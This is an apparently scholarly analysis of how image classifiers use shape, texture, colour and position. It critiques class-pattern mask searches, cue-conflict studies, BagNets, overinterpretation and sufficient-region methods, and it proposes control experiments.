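An experimenter could separate the effects of arrangement and colour by altering finished patterns. Painting all the kept pixels the same grey would preserve the arrangement and remove the colours, while moving the green pixels to the positions in another class's pattern would do the reverse. If the grey frog pattern still converts many images and the rearranged green pixels don't, the effect comes from the arrangement.

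### What a white canvas can express

The white canvas avoids the green-frog problem because every pixel on it is the same. Zhao and colleagues report that white-canvas patterns still contain clear shapes, which makes these patterns the best evidence for the shape claim.

However, we cannot tell from the absence of colour in these patterns whether the network uses colour. Suppose a network relies on yellow to recognise school buses. At some pixel, the gradient of the log probability is +0.02 for red, +0.02 for green and −0.04 for blue, and the background is mid-grey (0.5 in all three channels). A yellow canvas pixel raises red and green to 1 and lowers blue to 0, which increases the log probability by 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.04. A white pixel raises all three to 1, which changes it by 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0. The search would drop the white pixel, and the finished pattern would show no trace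 of the network's reliance on yellow.

Dark parts have a similar problem. A white canvas can represent a dark hull only as a gap in the white, and the background photograph shows through it.

Texture is different, because a mask can create it on a white canvas. Keeping every other row of pixels produces stripes, and keeping isolated pixels produces dots. If a network recognised tigers mainly by their stripes, the search could in principle find white stripes, so their absence is some evidence that it does not.

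How much the patterns show about shape and texture depends on the limit on their size. Stripes with gaps of equal width use half the pixels in the area they cover, so a pattern limited to 5% of the pixels can fill at most a tenth of the picture with them. Outlines need far fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, a square outline 13 pixels across uses 48 of the 51 available pixels. On ImageNet, a square outline 200 pixels across and three pixels thick uses 2,364 of about 2,500. The limit therefore favours lines over textured surfaces, even if the network responds to both.

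The search may also lose textures. A filter that responds to stripes will often respond about as well when the stripes shift by a pixel, so different background photographs may push the mask towards different alignments and partly cancel each other out. If each pixel of a texture has only a small effect, many mask values will also end up intermediate, and the final threshold will remove them. Running the search at 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% would show whether textures appear once there is room for them.

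Zhao and colleagues suggest that white canvases work less well on ImageNet because networks learn more complex patterns, associated with texture, from high-resolution photographs. If they are right, white-canvas patterns miss some of what an ImageNet network has learned about texture, which the researchers play down in their claim about shape.

### Patterns at different stages of training

Zhao and colleagues also searched for patterns after 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100 passes through the training images (epochs), as the network's accuracy rose from 31% to 94%. The early patterns looked like bars, and the later ones increasingly resembled the outlines of objects.

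This is useful evidence because the penalty, the threshold and the pattern size do not depend on how long the network has trained. If they alone produced the outlines, the outlines should have been there after three epochs. The canvas could complicate this comparison. If an experimenter picks the photograph that each network recognises most confidently, networks at 31% and 94% accuracy may get different photographs, and a clearer photograph could give a clearer outline. Using white canvases, or the same photograph at every stage, would rule this out.

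In this sequence, the patterns look more like objects as the network improves, but that doesn't mean the network improved by learning outlines. A network learns many things between the third epoch and the hundredth, and the mask search can show only some of them.

### Robust and nonrobust training data

A stronger test changes what the network can learn. Ilyas and others created two altered versions of CIFAR-10 by perturbing its training images. The robust version retains only the features that an adversarially trained network uses, while the nonrobust version retains only the predictive but fragile features that a normally trained network uses. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each altered version and two more on the natural images, one normally and one adversarially. They then ran the mask search on all four networks, with patterns covering 10% of the picture.

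| Training images | Training method | What the patterns looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Standard | Object shapes with some background noise |
| Nonrobust | Standard | Mostly background noise |
| Robust | Standard | Much less noise, but sometimes with part of the object missing, such as the deer's body |
| Natural | Adversarial | Clear, simplified shapes with more connected regions and much less noise |

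The nonrobust result may be the study's best support for the method, because it shows that the search doesn't produce object shapes from every network. When a network has learned features that mean nothing to people, the resulting patterns are meaningless to them too. The shapes from the naturally trained network therefore probably reflect something about that network.

The same result makes the patterns from natural data harder to interpret. A naturally trained network can use both robust and nonrobust features, and its patterns contain both shapes and noise. Since the nonrobust features help to predict the class, the "noise" in a ship pattern may be evidence for "ship" that people can't recognise. This fits the earlier finding that a strong smoothing penalty removes at least half of a pattern's predictive power.

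Ilyas and others used an adversarially trained network to build the robust data, so the robust data and the adversarially trained network do not provide independent evidence. Their patterns could share a bias of adversarial training. The missing body of the deer suggests such a bias, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that losing such parts could make networks trained on the robust data generalise poorly.

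Adversarial training should make a pattern cleaner because it teaches the network to keep its classification when many pixels change slightly. The search can then gain less from many faint contributions spread over the picture. But a finished class pattern replaces pixels completely, which can change them far more than the perturbations used in adversarial training, so scattered opaque pixels may still have an effect.

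In 2019, Santurkar and others generated images with a single adversarially trained classifier. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) cites this among the work suggesting that robust networks capture more meaningful features. Synthesis is in one way a more demanding test than a mask search, because the optimisation can set every pixel and has no photograph to supply a shape. With a normal classifier, the result is usually static. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to the small, coordinated changes that produce static, so the optimisation has to make other kinds of changes.

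Both methods therefore suggest that adversarially trained networks depend more on features people can recognise. We can't extend this conclusion to normally trained networks, which the main shape claim is about.

### The dispute over texture

Zhao and colleagues present their shapes as qualifying a well-known result that points the other way. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks follow shape or texture when the two conflict. They defined shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette. They defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as a picture of elephant skin or one full of bottles.

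Researchers made 1,280 "conflict images" by combining 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures. They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. One conflict image showed a cat with elephant skin. The images covered 16 everyday categories, and all four networks in the study had correctly classified the original pictures. Ten people saw each conflict image for a fraction of a second and chose a category.

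The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) writes it as

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{correct-shape}}}{N_{\text{correct-shape}} + N_{\text{correct-texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. A normal ResNet-50 classified the image of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 64% probability.

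The formula leaves out images where the answer matches neither cue. If a network follows shape on 11 of 100 images, texture on 39 and neither on 50, its shape bias is 22%, even though it followed texture on fewer than half of the images. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the conflict images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

The patterns can contain shapes even if a network has this texture bias. The cue-conflict test measures whether the network follows shape or texture when the two conflict, whereas the mask search looks for any pattern that can change the prediction. A network could follow texture 78% of the time in the cue-conflict test and still respond to a well-chosen outline.

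Pasting a class pattern onto a photograph creates another sort of conflict. A ship pattern pasted onto a frog photograph covers only 5% of the image and leaves most of the frog's skin visible. On CIFAR-10, such patterns still change the classifier's prediction to the pattern's class for more than half of the images, so texture evidently doesn't always determine the prediction. However, the comparison favours the pattern, because only the pattern was optimised.

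The bias also depends on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained first on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then on the repainted ones had a shape bias of 81%. Without further training on ordinary photographs, it included the correct class in its top five predictions for 82.6% of them. A network trained only on ordinary photographs did so for just 16.4% of the repainted ones. ResNet-50 can evidently learn to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to encourage this.

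### How far small patches can go

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed how little information about overall shape a classifier needs. They modified ResNet-50 by replacing many of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions. In the resulting networks, called BagNets, each position in the last layer depends on a square patch of the image only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes a logit for every class from each patch, then averages the logits over all the patches, so the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the result.

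BagNets using patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the picture, had the correct class among their top five guesses 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet. Patches of 33 by 33 pixels raised this to 87.6%, not far below the 92.9% of a normal ResNet-50. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNets on the repainted photographs, which had lost most of their local evidence, accuracy fell sharply, from 70.0% to 10.0% for the 9-pixel version.

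BagNets show that ImageNet photographs can be classified fairly well without whole outlines, but not that normal networks classify them that way. Brendel and Bethge found some evidence that VGG-16 does. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when an algorithm scrambled the pictures into textures, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets, the type of network that produced the class patterns, so there is no matching figure for them.

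Small patches can also contain shapes, such as a flamingo's beak. The patches with the strongest evidence for "tench" showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people often hold the fish up for the camera. If a mask search for "tench" returned the outlines of fingers, it would have found a real, predictive shape, but one from the angler's hand rather than the fish.

### The 2025 re-examination

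Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test exaggerates the difference between networks and people. In their view, the supposed texture cues also carry colour and pieces of contour. These cues cover the background as well as the object, which gives them an advantage in networks that combine evidence from all over the picture. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the objects, which may have steered them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows conflict images in which outlines from the texture picture remain visible, an example of the first problem.

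Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. The test used 800 photographs in 16 categories, and the twenty participants chose from written names rather than icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

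| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 | 0.969 |
| Swin (transformer) | 0.924 | 0.713 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
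| CLIP (transformer trained with images and text) | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The basic ResNet-50 loses about a fifth of its accuracy when texture is reduced and nearly three quarters when the picture is cut into small squares and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training makes them less dependent on it. ViT has almost the same profile as the ResNet-50 with modern training, so the vision transformers don't form a distinct group. CLIP's profile is closest to that of people. All four transformers have more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50, so architecture may not be the only cause of differences between transformers and convolutional networks.

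The treatments differed in strength, though. By the researchers' own measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, which could explain some of the gap between 0.795 and 0.276. The shuffle also creates artificial edges between squares. A further experiment, which suppressed two kinds of information at once, is more convincing. Networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

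This result also conflicts less with BagNets than the papers' titles suggest. Each square in the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch fits entirely inside it in only 25 of 1,369 possible positions. The shuffle therefore breaks up about 98% of these patches, and a network that used only small patches would probably do badly too. With the 3 by 3 grid, about a third of the patches stay intact, and the ResNet-50 keeps most of its accuracy.

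Both findings make sense if networks rely heavily on arrangements a few dozen pixels across, such as a beak, an eye or the edge of a wheel. Burgert and colleagues call these local shapes. Geirhos and colleagues contrast local textures with global shape, and allow a texture to contain small shapes. The dispute is therefore partly about how to define "shape" and "texture".

A network may respond to the whole outline in a class pattern or to a collection of local shapes. A ship pattern may show a hull and a funnel in the right places, while the network responds separately to the corner of the funnel and a stretch of the hull. To test this, one could cut the pattern into squares, shuffle them as Burgert and colleagues did, and paste the result onto the same backgrounds. If the shuffled pattern works nearly as well as the original, the network doesn't need the outline that a person sees. The squares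 would have to be large enough to keep the local shapes intact, because otherwise a failure could come from losing either the outline or the local shapes.

How much a classifier relies on shape, texture or colour may depend on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues found that the same ResNet-50 design depended more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. Even if networks do learn the shapes of ships and airplanes, that would not show that deep networks learn shapes in general.

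### Predictive pixels that mean nothing to people

The most serious challenge to the shape claim comes from Carter and colleagues. They found that networks can make confident predictions from small sets of unmodified pixels that don't look like anything to people. They call this overinterpretation.

Their method starts with a complete photograph and repeatedly removes the pixel whose removal least reduces the network's confidence in its original answer. They replace each removed pixel with the average value over all images. On CIFAR-10, they stopped with 5% of the pixels left, about 51, the same number as in most of the CIFAR-10 class patterns. They then tested the networks on these reduced images and also trained new networks on such images alone.

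| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New networks trained and tested on selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

Four people classified 100 of these sparse images and got 19.2% right on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. They may have used colour, since a few blue pixels suggest sky, and therefore an airplane, ship or bird. The networks' confidence was, if anything, slightly higher on the sparse images than on the complete ones.

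On ImageNet, a network needed only 9% of an image's pixels on average to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels tended to lie near the border. For a pizza they showed mainly the plate and table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they showed sky. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also overinterpreted its images, so the cleaner patterns from adversarial training don't mean that such a network has stopped responding to pixels that look meaningless.

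The first two columns of the table match almost perfectly because the method selects pixels that preserve the network's prediction, so accuracy stays the same by design whenever the method succeeds. The finding is that it almost always succeeds with only 5% of the pixels. The other 95% may still affect the network's prediction when they are present.

Carter and colleagues take the last column as proof that the sparse pixels contain valid statistical signals in the dataset, since new networks trained on them did well on test images. But the choice of pixels could also reveal the class, because the first network chose them on the basis of its own prediction, which was usually correct. If it tends to keep pixels from the lower edge for ships and from the middle for frogs, a new network can learn the class from the positions alone. Painting all the kept pixels white and repeating the training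 would show how much of the accuracy comes from position. The networks trained on random pixels don't have this problem, and they reached only 50% to 54%, which is still about five times better than guessing.

A class pattern has to work unchanged on thousands of unrelated photographs. This is a harder test than these sparse images face, because Carter and colleagues choose different pixels for every photograph and show them on an empty background. The sparse images also work poorly on other networks. One ResNet18 classified the sparse images made from it with 94.8% accuracy, but for a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, accuracy on them was 25.8%. The patterns of Zhao and colleagues do transfer between separately trained networks.

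Even so, if 51 pixels can produce a confident and usually correct prediction without resembling anything, the fact that a ship pattern's 51 pixels are predictive is no evidence that they depict a ship. The case for a shape then depends on how the pattern looks to people. Carter and colleagues' human test could measure that by asking people to name the class from the kept pixels alone.

Even when people can recognise an object in a pattern, the network may be responding to something else. Moving each kept pixel by one or two places in a random direction would help to settle this, especially on ImageNet, where a guitar's outline would become slightly ragged but still look like a guitar to people. If the ragged pattern still makes the network classify most photographs as guitars, the network is responding to something like the outline. If the pattern loses its effect, the exact positions of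 the pixels mattered, and the guitar shape that people see contributed little.

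## Whether networks detect class evidence at several locations

Zhao and colleagues found some ImageNet patterns that show more than one object, including those for "acorn", "ant", "rose hip" and "slot" (a slot machine). Many of the objects are off-centre, and similar shapes appear in different places on different canvases. In the January version of the paper, they conclude that the network learns class patterns at multiple locations. In the February version, they conjecture that this happens because training photographs show objects of the same class in different places, so the model "learns to remember more than one objects at various locations".

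The photographic canvas could explain much of this. Rose hips grow in clusters and casinos put slot machines in rows, so a photograph of either often contains several, and the mask search can only select them where they appear in the photograph.

The penalty on large masks is too weak to remove a second acorn when one would be enough. With $\alpha = 0.2$, an acorn covering 2.5% of the picture adds only 0.005 to the loss, which is offset if the acorn raises the target's probability from 99.0% to 99.5%. The final threshold then keeps 5% of the pixels, whether or not the classification depends on all of them. A second acorn in the pattern therefore shows only that the canvas had a second acorn and that it helped the classification a little, or at least didn't harm it.

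### Learned in several places or detected in several places

A network could respond to acorns in different parts of a picture in at least three ways. It might have a single acorn detector that works anywhere, so that one acorn is enough. It might add up the evidence from all positions, so that two acorns count for more than one. Or it might have separate detectors for different positions, such as one for an acorn at the top left and another for an acorn at the bottom right.

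Let $e_{ij}$ be the strength of the acorn evidence at position $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. In simplified form, the three possibilities are

$$S = \max_{i,j} e_{ij}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} e_{ij}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} u_{ij}\, e_{ij}$$

where the weights $u_{ij}$ depend on the position. Only position-tied memories fit the claim that the network *learns* patterns at multiple locations. With the other two, the network has learned what an acorn looks like once and can detect it in many places. All three are compatible with a pattern that contains two acorns.

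### What convolution and averaging predict

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image. When a training photograph with an acorn on the left changes a filter's weights, the change also applies on the right. The network therefore doesn't need training photographs with acorns in every position to detect them there, so the variety of positions in the photographs is no reason to expect a separate memory for each one.

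ResNet-50 then averages the local evidence over a 7 by 7 grid. Suppose that two positions score 20 for "acorn" and the other 47 score 0. The logit is

$$\frac{20 + 20 + 47 \times 0}{49} = \frac{40}{49} \approx 0.82$$

If the two scores of 20 move to other positions, the logit is still 40/49. If one of them drops to zero, the logit falls to 20/49, or about 0.41, and the odds of "acorn" against a class whose logit is unchanged fall by a third. If the network took the maximum instead of the average, the logit would be 20 with one acorn or two.

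The last layer of ResNet-50 therefore favours adding up class evidence across positions, whether or not those positions belong to the same object. One large acorn that scores 20 at each of ten positions has the same effect as ten small acorns that each score 20 at one position.

### Where this arithmetic fails

The example treats each local score as depending only on what is at that position. This is nearly true in a BagNet, because each score comes from a small patch. In ResNet-50, each position in the final grid can be influenced by a region more than 400 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel picture. Moving one acorn can therefore change the scores at all 49 positions, and a high score may depend on both acorns being present.

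Shifts can also change the output because the network discards detail between layers. ResNet-50 halves the width of its feature maps five times, from 224 to 7, by moving its filters two steps at a time (a stride of 2). If a layer receives the values 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0 and keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh, it loses the 9, and the average of what remains is 0. If the picture moves one place to the right, the layer keeps the 9, and the average becomes 2.25. Averaging at the end can't recover a value that an earlier layer has dropped. The effect is milder in a real network because the filters mostly overlap. Even so, Azulay and Weiss found that shifts of a few pixels, or even one, could change the predictions of modern networks, and they attributed this to this kind of subsampling.

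Five halvings reduce the resolution by a factor of 32, so a shift of exactly 32 pixels moves everything on the final grid by one position. Away from the edges, the local scores should stay the same. A shift of 16 pixels may change them. If the network still recognises a pattern after a 32-pixel shift but not after a 16-pixel shift, the cause is the stride rather than a memorised position.

The edges are a separate problem. A filter centred on an edge pixel needs values from outside the picture, and most networks fill these in with zeros, which is called padding. Suppose that a filter adds up each pixel and its two neighbours, and apply it twice to a uniform row of five ones:

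$$1,1,1,1,1 \;\rightarrow\; 2,3,3,3,2 \;\rightarrow\; 5,8,9,8,5$$

The row contained no information about position, but after two layers the values differ between the edge, the centre and the places between them. A filter that replaces each value with its left neighbour would turn the same row into 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, which marks the left edge. Islam and others showed that position can be read from the feature maps of trained networks and that padding is an important source of this information. Kayhan and van Gemert showed that convolutional networks can use absolute position to classify images. So a convolutional network doesn't need to learn patterns tied to particular positions, but it may still do so. Training can also encourage this, and a backdoored ResNet-50 trained with its trigger in only one place learned roughly where the trigger belonged.

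Some of the older networks in the experiments below have no averaging layer. AlexNet, VGG and LeNet feed their last feature maps into fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every feature at every position. Those layers can learn that an acorn counts for more in the middle than in a corner, much like the weights $u_{ij}$ above. Findings from these networks therefore don't necessarily apply to ResNet-50.

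Vision transformers process every patch with the same weights, but their attention layers let distant patches affect one another directly. The original design adds a position code to each patch, because without it the network would give the same result if the patches were shuffled. A transformer can therefore tie evidence to positions without relying on padding, and its design doesn't guarantee the same output when an object moves.

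### Removing repeated parts from synthetic images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) describe an early experiment on repetition in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They bred synthetic pictures with an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes existing pictures and keeps the one that the network assigns to each class most confidently. A small program drew each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. After 5,000 generations, their version of AlexNet had a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, although people wouldn't have recognised most of the pictures.

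Many of the pictures repeated one element. The repetition might have raised the network's confidence, or it might have come from the small programs that generated the pictures, which can contain sine functions and so repeat elements without added complexity. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, confidence dropped slightly for many of the pictures. They concluded that the extra copies had raised confidence and that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the global structure of objects. A network that had learned the structure of a fox should be less confident about a picture with many pairs of fox ears.

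This supports the idea that evidence adds up, and the small size of the drop counts against it less than it seems to. A confidence of 99.99% corresponds to log-odds of 9.2, and 99% to log-odds of 4.6. Removing half the copies could therefore halve the evidence while lowering the confidence only from 99.99% to 99%.

The conclusion about global structure is less secure. One evolved picture, for "remote control", shows a grid of buttons like the one on a real remote control, so removing some buttons damages the global structure as well as reducing the number of copies. Comparing this picture with the fox would help, since no real fox has several pairs of ears.

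The same paper includes a partial test of whether position matters. Its ImageNet pictures made pixel by pixel look like static and are 256 pixels wide. The confidence for each picture was an average over ten crops, each 227 pixels wide. Five crops came from the corners and the centre, and the other five were their mirror images. For 45 classes the average was at least 99%, so every crop must have scored at least 90%. The network's response therefore survived shifts of up to 29 pixels and a left-right flip. This is evidence against a dependence on exact positions, although the static fills the entire picture, so every crop still contains plenty of it.

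Class evidence seems more tied to position in the handwritten-digit pictures than in any of the ImageNet pictures. Pictures that LeNet classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in their lower half, and Nguyen and colleagues saw similar features in 50 further runs. A handwritten 2 has its bar at the bottom, and all the training digits are centred, so the height of a bar is useful information, which LeNet's fully connected layers can store. Nobody tested this by moving the bar to the upper half.

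### Several regions that are each enough

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for multiple sources of evidence in ordinary photographs. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and searched for sufficient regions, which are minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence when all other patches are black.

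Forty-nine patches allow more than 500 trillion combinations, too many to test individually, so the study used a beam search. In its widest version, it starts from the 15 patches that a heat map marks as most important. It tries adding other highly ranked patches to each one, keeps the 15 best combinations and repeats until the classifier's confidence is high enough. For about 80% of the images, VGG needed ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture.

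The published numbers conflict on how many images have two or more separate regions. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 regions per image that share no patches, with two as the most common number. But their breakdown of the same search lists one such region for 79% of images, two for 15%, three for 2% and four for 1%, which gives an average of about 1.2. The few images missing from the breakdown could raise the average to 1.87 only if the spread were far larger than the one reported. According to the breakdown, about 18% of images have at least two separate regions.

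The true share of images with two or more sufficient regions is probably higher than that breakdown suggests, because wider searches found more regions. With a beam of 3 instead of 15, only 13% of images had two or more. The search also favours places that the heat map ranks highly, so it can easily miss a sufficient region elsewhere. The reported average was slightly lower for ResNet-50, at 1.73, than for VGG, but Shitole and colleagues suspect that differences in the heat maps caused this.

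They describe the results as a logical "or", meaning that the network can recognise a goldfinch from any one of several regions. However, simply adding the evidence from each region can produce the same results, because confidence flattens out near 100%. Suppose the full photograph gives "goldfinch" log-odds of 10 against all other classes combined, or 99.995% confidence, and two separate regions contribute 5 each. Either region alone gives 99.3%, which passes the 90% test. Each region therefore counts as sufficient, although removing one halves the evidence.

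Separate regions also do not have to contain the same feature. A goldfinch's head may be enough to identify the class in one region, and its wing may be enough in another. This would show that evidence exists in several places, but it would not show whether a head detector works everywhere.

VGG classified a photograph of a seashore as "shopping cart" because a coastal fence looks like one. Its confidence was more than 83% with the fence and its reflection visible, and 52% with the fence alone. The reflection alone wasn't enough to produce the classification. Adding the reflection to the fence raised the log-odds from about 0.1 to about 1.6. The reflection is roughly a second, upside-down copy of the fence in another place, and the network evidently used both. A single detector that needed only one copy would have gained little from the second. However, this is one photograph, and ripples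 or other details in the reflection may have mattered for a different reason.

Shitole and colleagues also tested whether this information helps people predict what the network will do. Participants saw ten pairs of partly covered images and chose the one in each pair that the network would classify more confidently. People who saw a diagram of three sufficient regions, and of how confidence fell as patches were removed from them, got 8.6 right on average. Those who saw an ordinary heat map got 5.3 or 5.4, hardly better than guessing. The regions therefore describe something about how the network behaves on partly covered images that were new to the participants.

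### Evidence that isn't the object

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, argue that the 90% criterion admits far too many regions, possibly thousands for one image, and doesn't require the class to be the network's top prediction. They drop the fixed grid and define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that gives the same top prediction as the full image when a masking colour covers the rest.

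Their method ranks pixels by causal responsibility, a number between 0 and 1. An element's responsibility is $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of elements in the smallest cause of the classification that includes that element. If an image contains two acorns, each treated as one element, and either is enough for the classification, deleting one changes nothing, so neither is a cause by itself. Deleting both changes the classification, so the smallest cause is the pair, and each acorn has a responsibility of 1/2. An experimenter who deletes only one part at a time can therefore wrongly conclude that none of the parts matters.

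Computing these values exactly isn't feasible for a whole image, so the method approximates them. Chockler and colleagues report that the method finds more explanations than Shitole and colleagues' search, even with the stricter definition.

In a photograph of a tennis player, a ResNet-50 classified two regions containing parts of the racket as "racket", each with a confidence of about 0.23. It also classified part of the player's shorts as "racket", with a confidence of 0.25. All three regions meet the new definition, because "racket" was the top answer each time. None would pass the 90% test unless the confidence for the full photograph were below about 0.28. The number of locations with "sufficient" evidence can therefore depend heavily on the definition.

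A class pattern for "racket" could likewise combine part of a racket with a piece of clothing, and a viewer might mistake them for two rackets.

### Convolutional networks and transformers compared

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) extended the patch search to a range of networks. They used the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images and filled the hidden areas with a blurred version of the photograph instead of black. After finding the sufficient regions, which may overlap, they deleted patches from them one at a time and counted the smaller combinations that kept at least half of the original confidence.

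| Network | Sufficient regions per image | Patches per region | Smaller combinations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training (one of three versions) | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
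| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network "compositional" if its confidence falls gradually as image patches are removed, and "disjunctive" if it needs only a few patches but can use any of several combinations. They describe the transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design ideas from transformers, as compositional, and the traditional convolutional networks as more disjunctive.

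The older ResNet-50 fits only half of this description. It loses confidence quickly, but it has fewer sufficient regions than Swin-T or DeiT-S, and its regions are nearly as large as those of DeiT-S. The networks with many small regions are those with newer training. If the networks in the canvas experiments resemble the older ResNet-50, they probably do not have especially many sufficient regions or tolerate missing pieces well.

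A few images could be responsible for most of the difference in the averages for smaller combinations. A region of 8 patches has 254 smaller combinations, so nine such regions have at most about 2,300. Swin-T's average of 7,268 must come largely from images with much bigger regions, unless the count includes some combinations more than once.

Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem with a more controlled comparison. They retrained two versions of ConvNeXt, both with smaller filters, that differed only in their normalisation layers, which rescale the activations inside the network. The average number of smaller combinations was 3,090 with layer normalisation, which rescales all feature maps together, and 673 with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map separately. Both versions averaged 9.31 sufficient regions, of almost the same size (6.56 and 6.50 patches). The same change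 in a version of Swin reduced the number of smaller combinations from 4,276 to 943. Shrinking the filters or attention windows reduced it by only about 40%.

They suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong feature maps dominate the prediction, and they found such maps when comparing activations in the ConvNeXt variants. ResNet-50 normally uses batch normalisation, so a class pattern on it may lose much of its effect when one piece is missing, even though the last layer only averages.

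A network that simply adds up the evidence from separate patches can still lose confidence rapidly when patches are removed. Suppose that an image without any relevant patches has log-odds of −8 for the class and that each of four patches adds 3. The confidence is 98% with all four patches, 73% with three and only 12% with two, so the network seems to need nearly all of them at once. Whether a sum looks like an "and" or an "or" depends on how far the total lies above the point where the prediction changes. Networks also differ in how steeply their confidence rises, which could explain some of the differences in the table.

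All these tests cover up large parts of a photograph, which convolutional networks handle badly. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Naseer and others in which a ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.1% when half the image regions were missing, while DeiT-S kept 70%. Filling the covered parts with blur instead of black probably helps, since Shitole and colleagues found smaller sufficient regions when they used blur.

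### Moving, deleting and copying parts of a pattern

Class patterns allow a better test because removing a piece of a pasted pattern uncovers the ordinary photograph underneath instead of leaving a black or blurred patch. The canvas studies didn't run this test. An experimenter would paste a finished pattern with two pieces, such as two acorns, onto many nontarget images, then shift the pattern, delete one acorn, or copy one acorn to an empty place, and record the mean "acorn" logit each time. Predictive power would be a poor measure here because it changes only when the top answer changes.

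With invented numbers, suppose that the original pattern raises the logit by 8 above its value for the plain photographs. The different accounts then predict the following increases:

| Account | Original pattern | Whole pattern shifted | One piece deleted | One piece copied elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detection anywhere is enough | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Evidence adds up over positions | 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
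| Separate memories tied to positions | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| The two pieces work only as a pair | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The last row covers a possibility that large receptive fields make realistic: the network may respond to a particular arrangement of the two pieces. Deleting each piece in turn would detect this. If $S_{AB}$, $S_A$, $S_B$ and $S_0$ are the mean logits with both pieces, with either one and with none, the interaction between the pieces is

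$$S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0$$

It is zero if the evidence simply adds up, negative if one piece makes the other partly redundant, and positive if each piece strengthens the other's effect. Real results will fall between the rows. A ResNet-50 might add up evidence from distant acorns, for example, but respond to two adjacent ones as a pair.

Shifting a pattern also changes which part of each background it covers. A pattern that moves away from the middle no longer hides the frog, so the experimenter should shift a pattern from another class in the same way and subtract the change this causes. The copied acorn covers extra pixels, so it needs a similar control, such as a piece of the same size from another class's pattern.

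A shifted pattern will probably lose some of its effect even in a network without memories tied to position, because the search chose the pixels for their effect in one place. On ImageNet, shifts of 32 and 64 pixels would keep the network's stride from adding to this loss. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so the experimenter would have to average over several small shifts instead.

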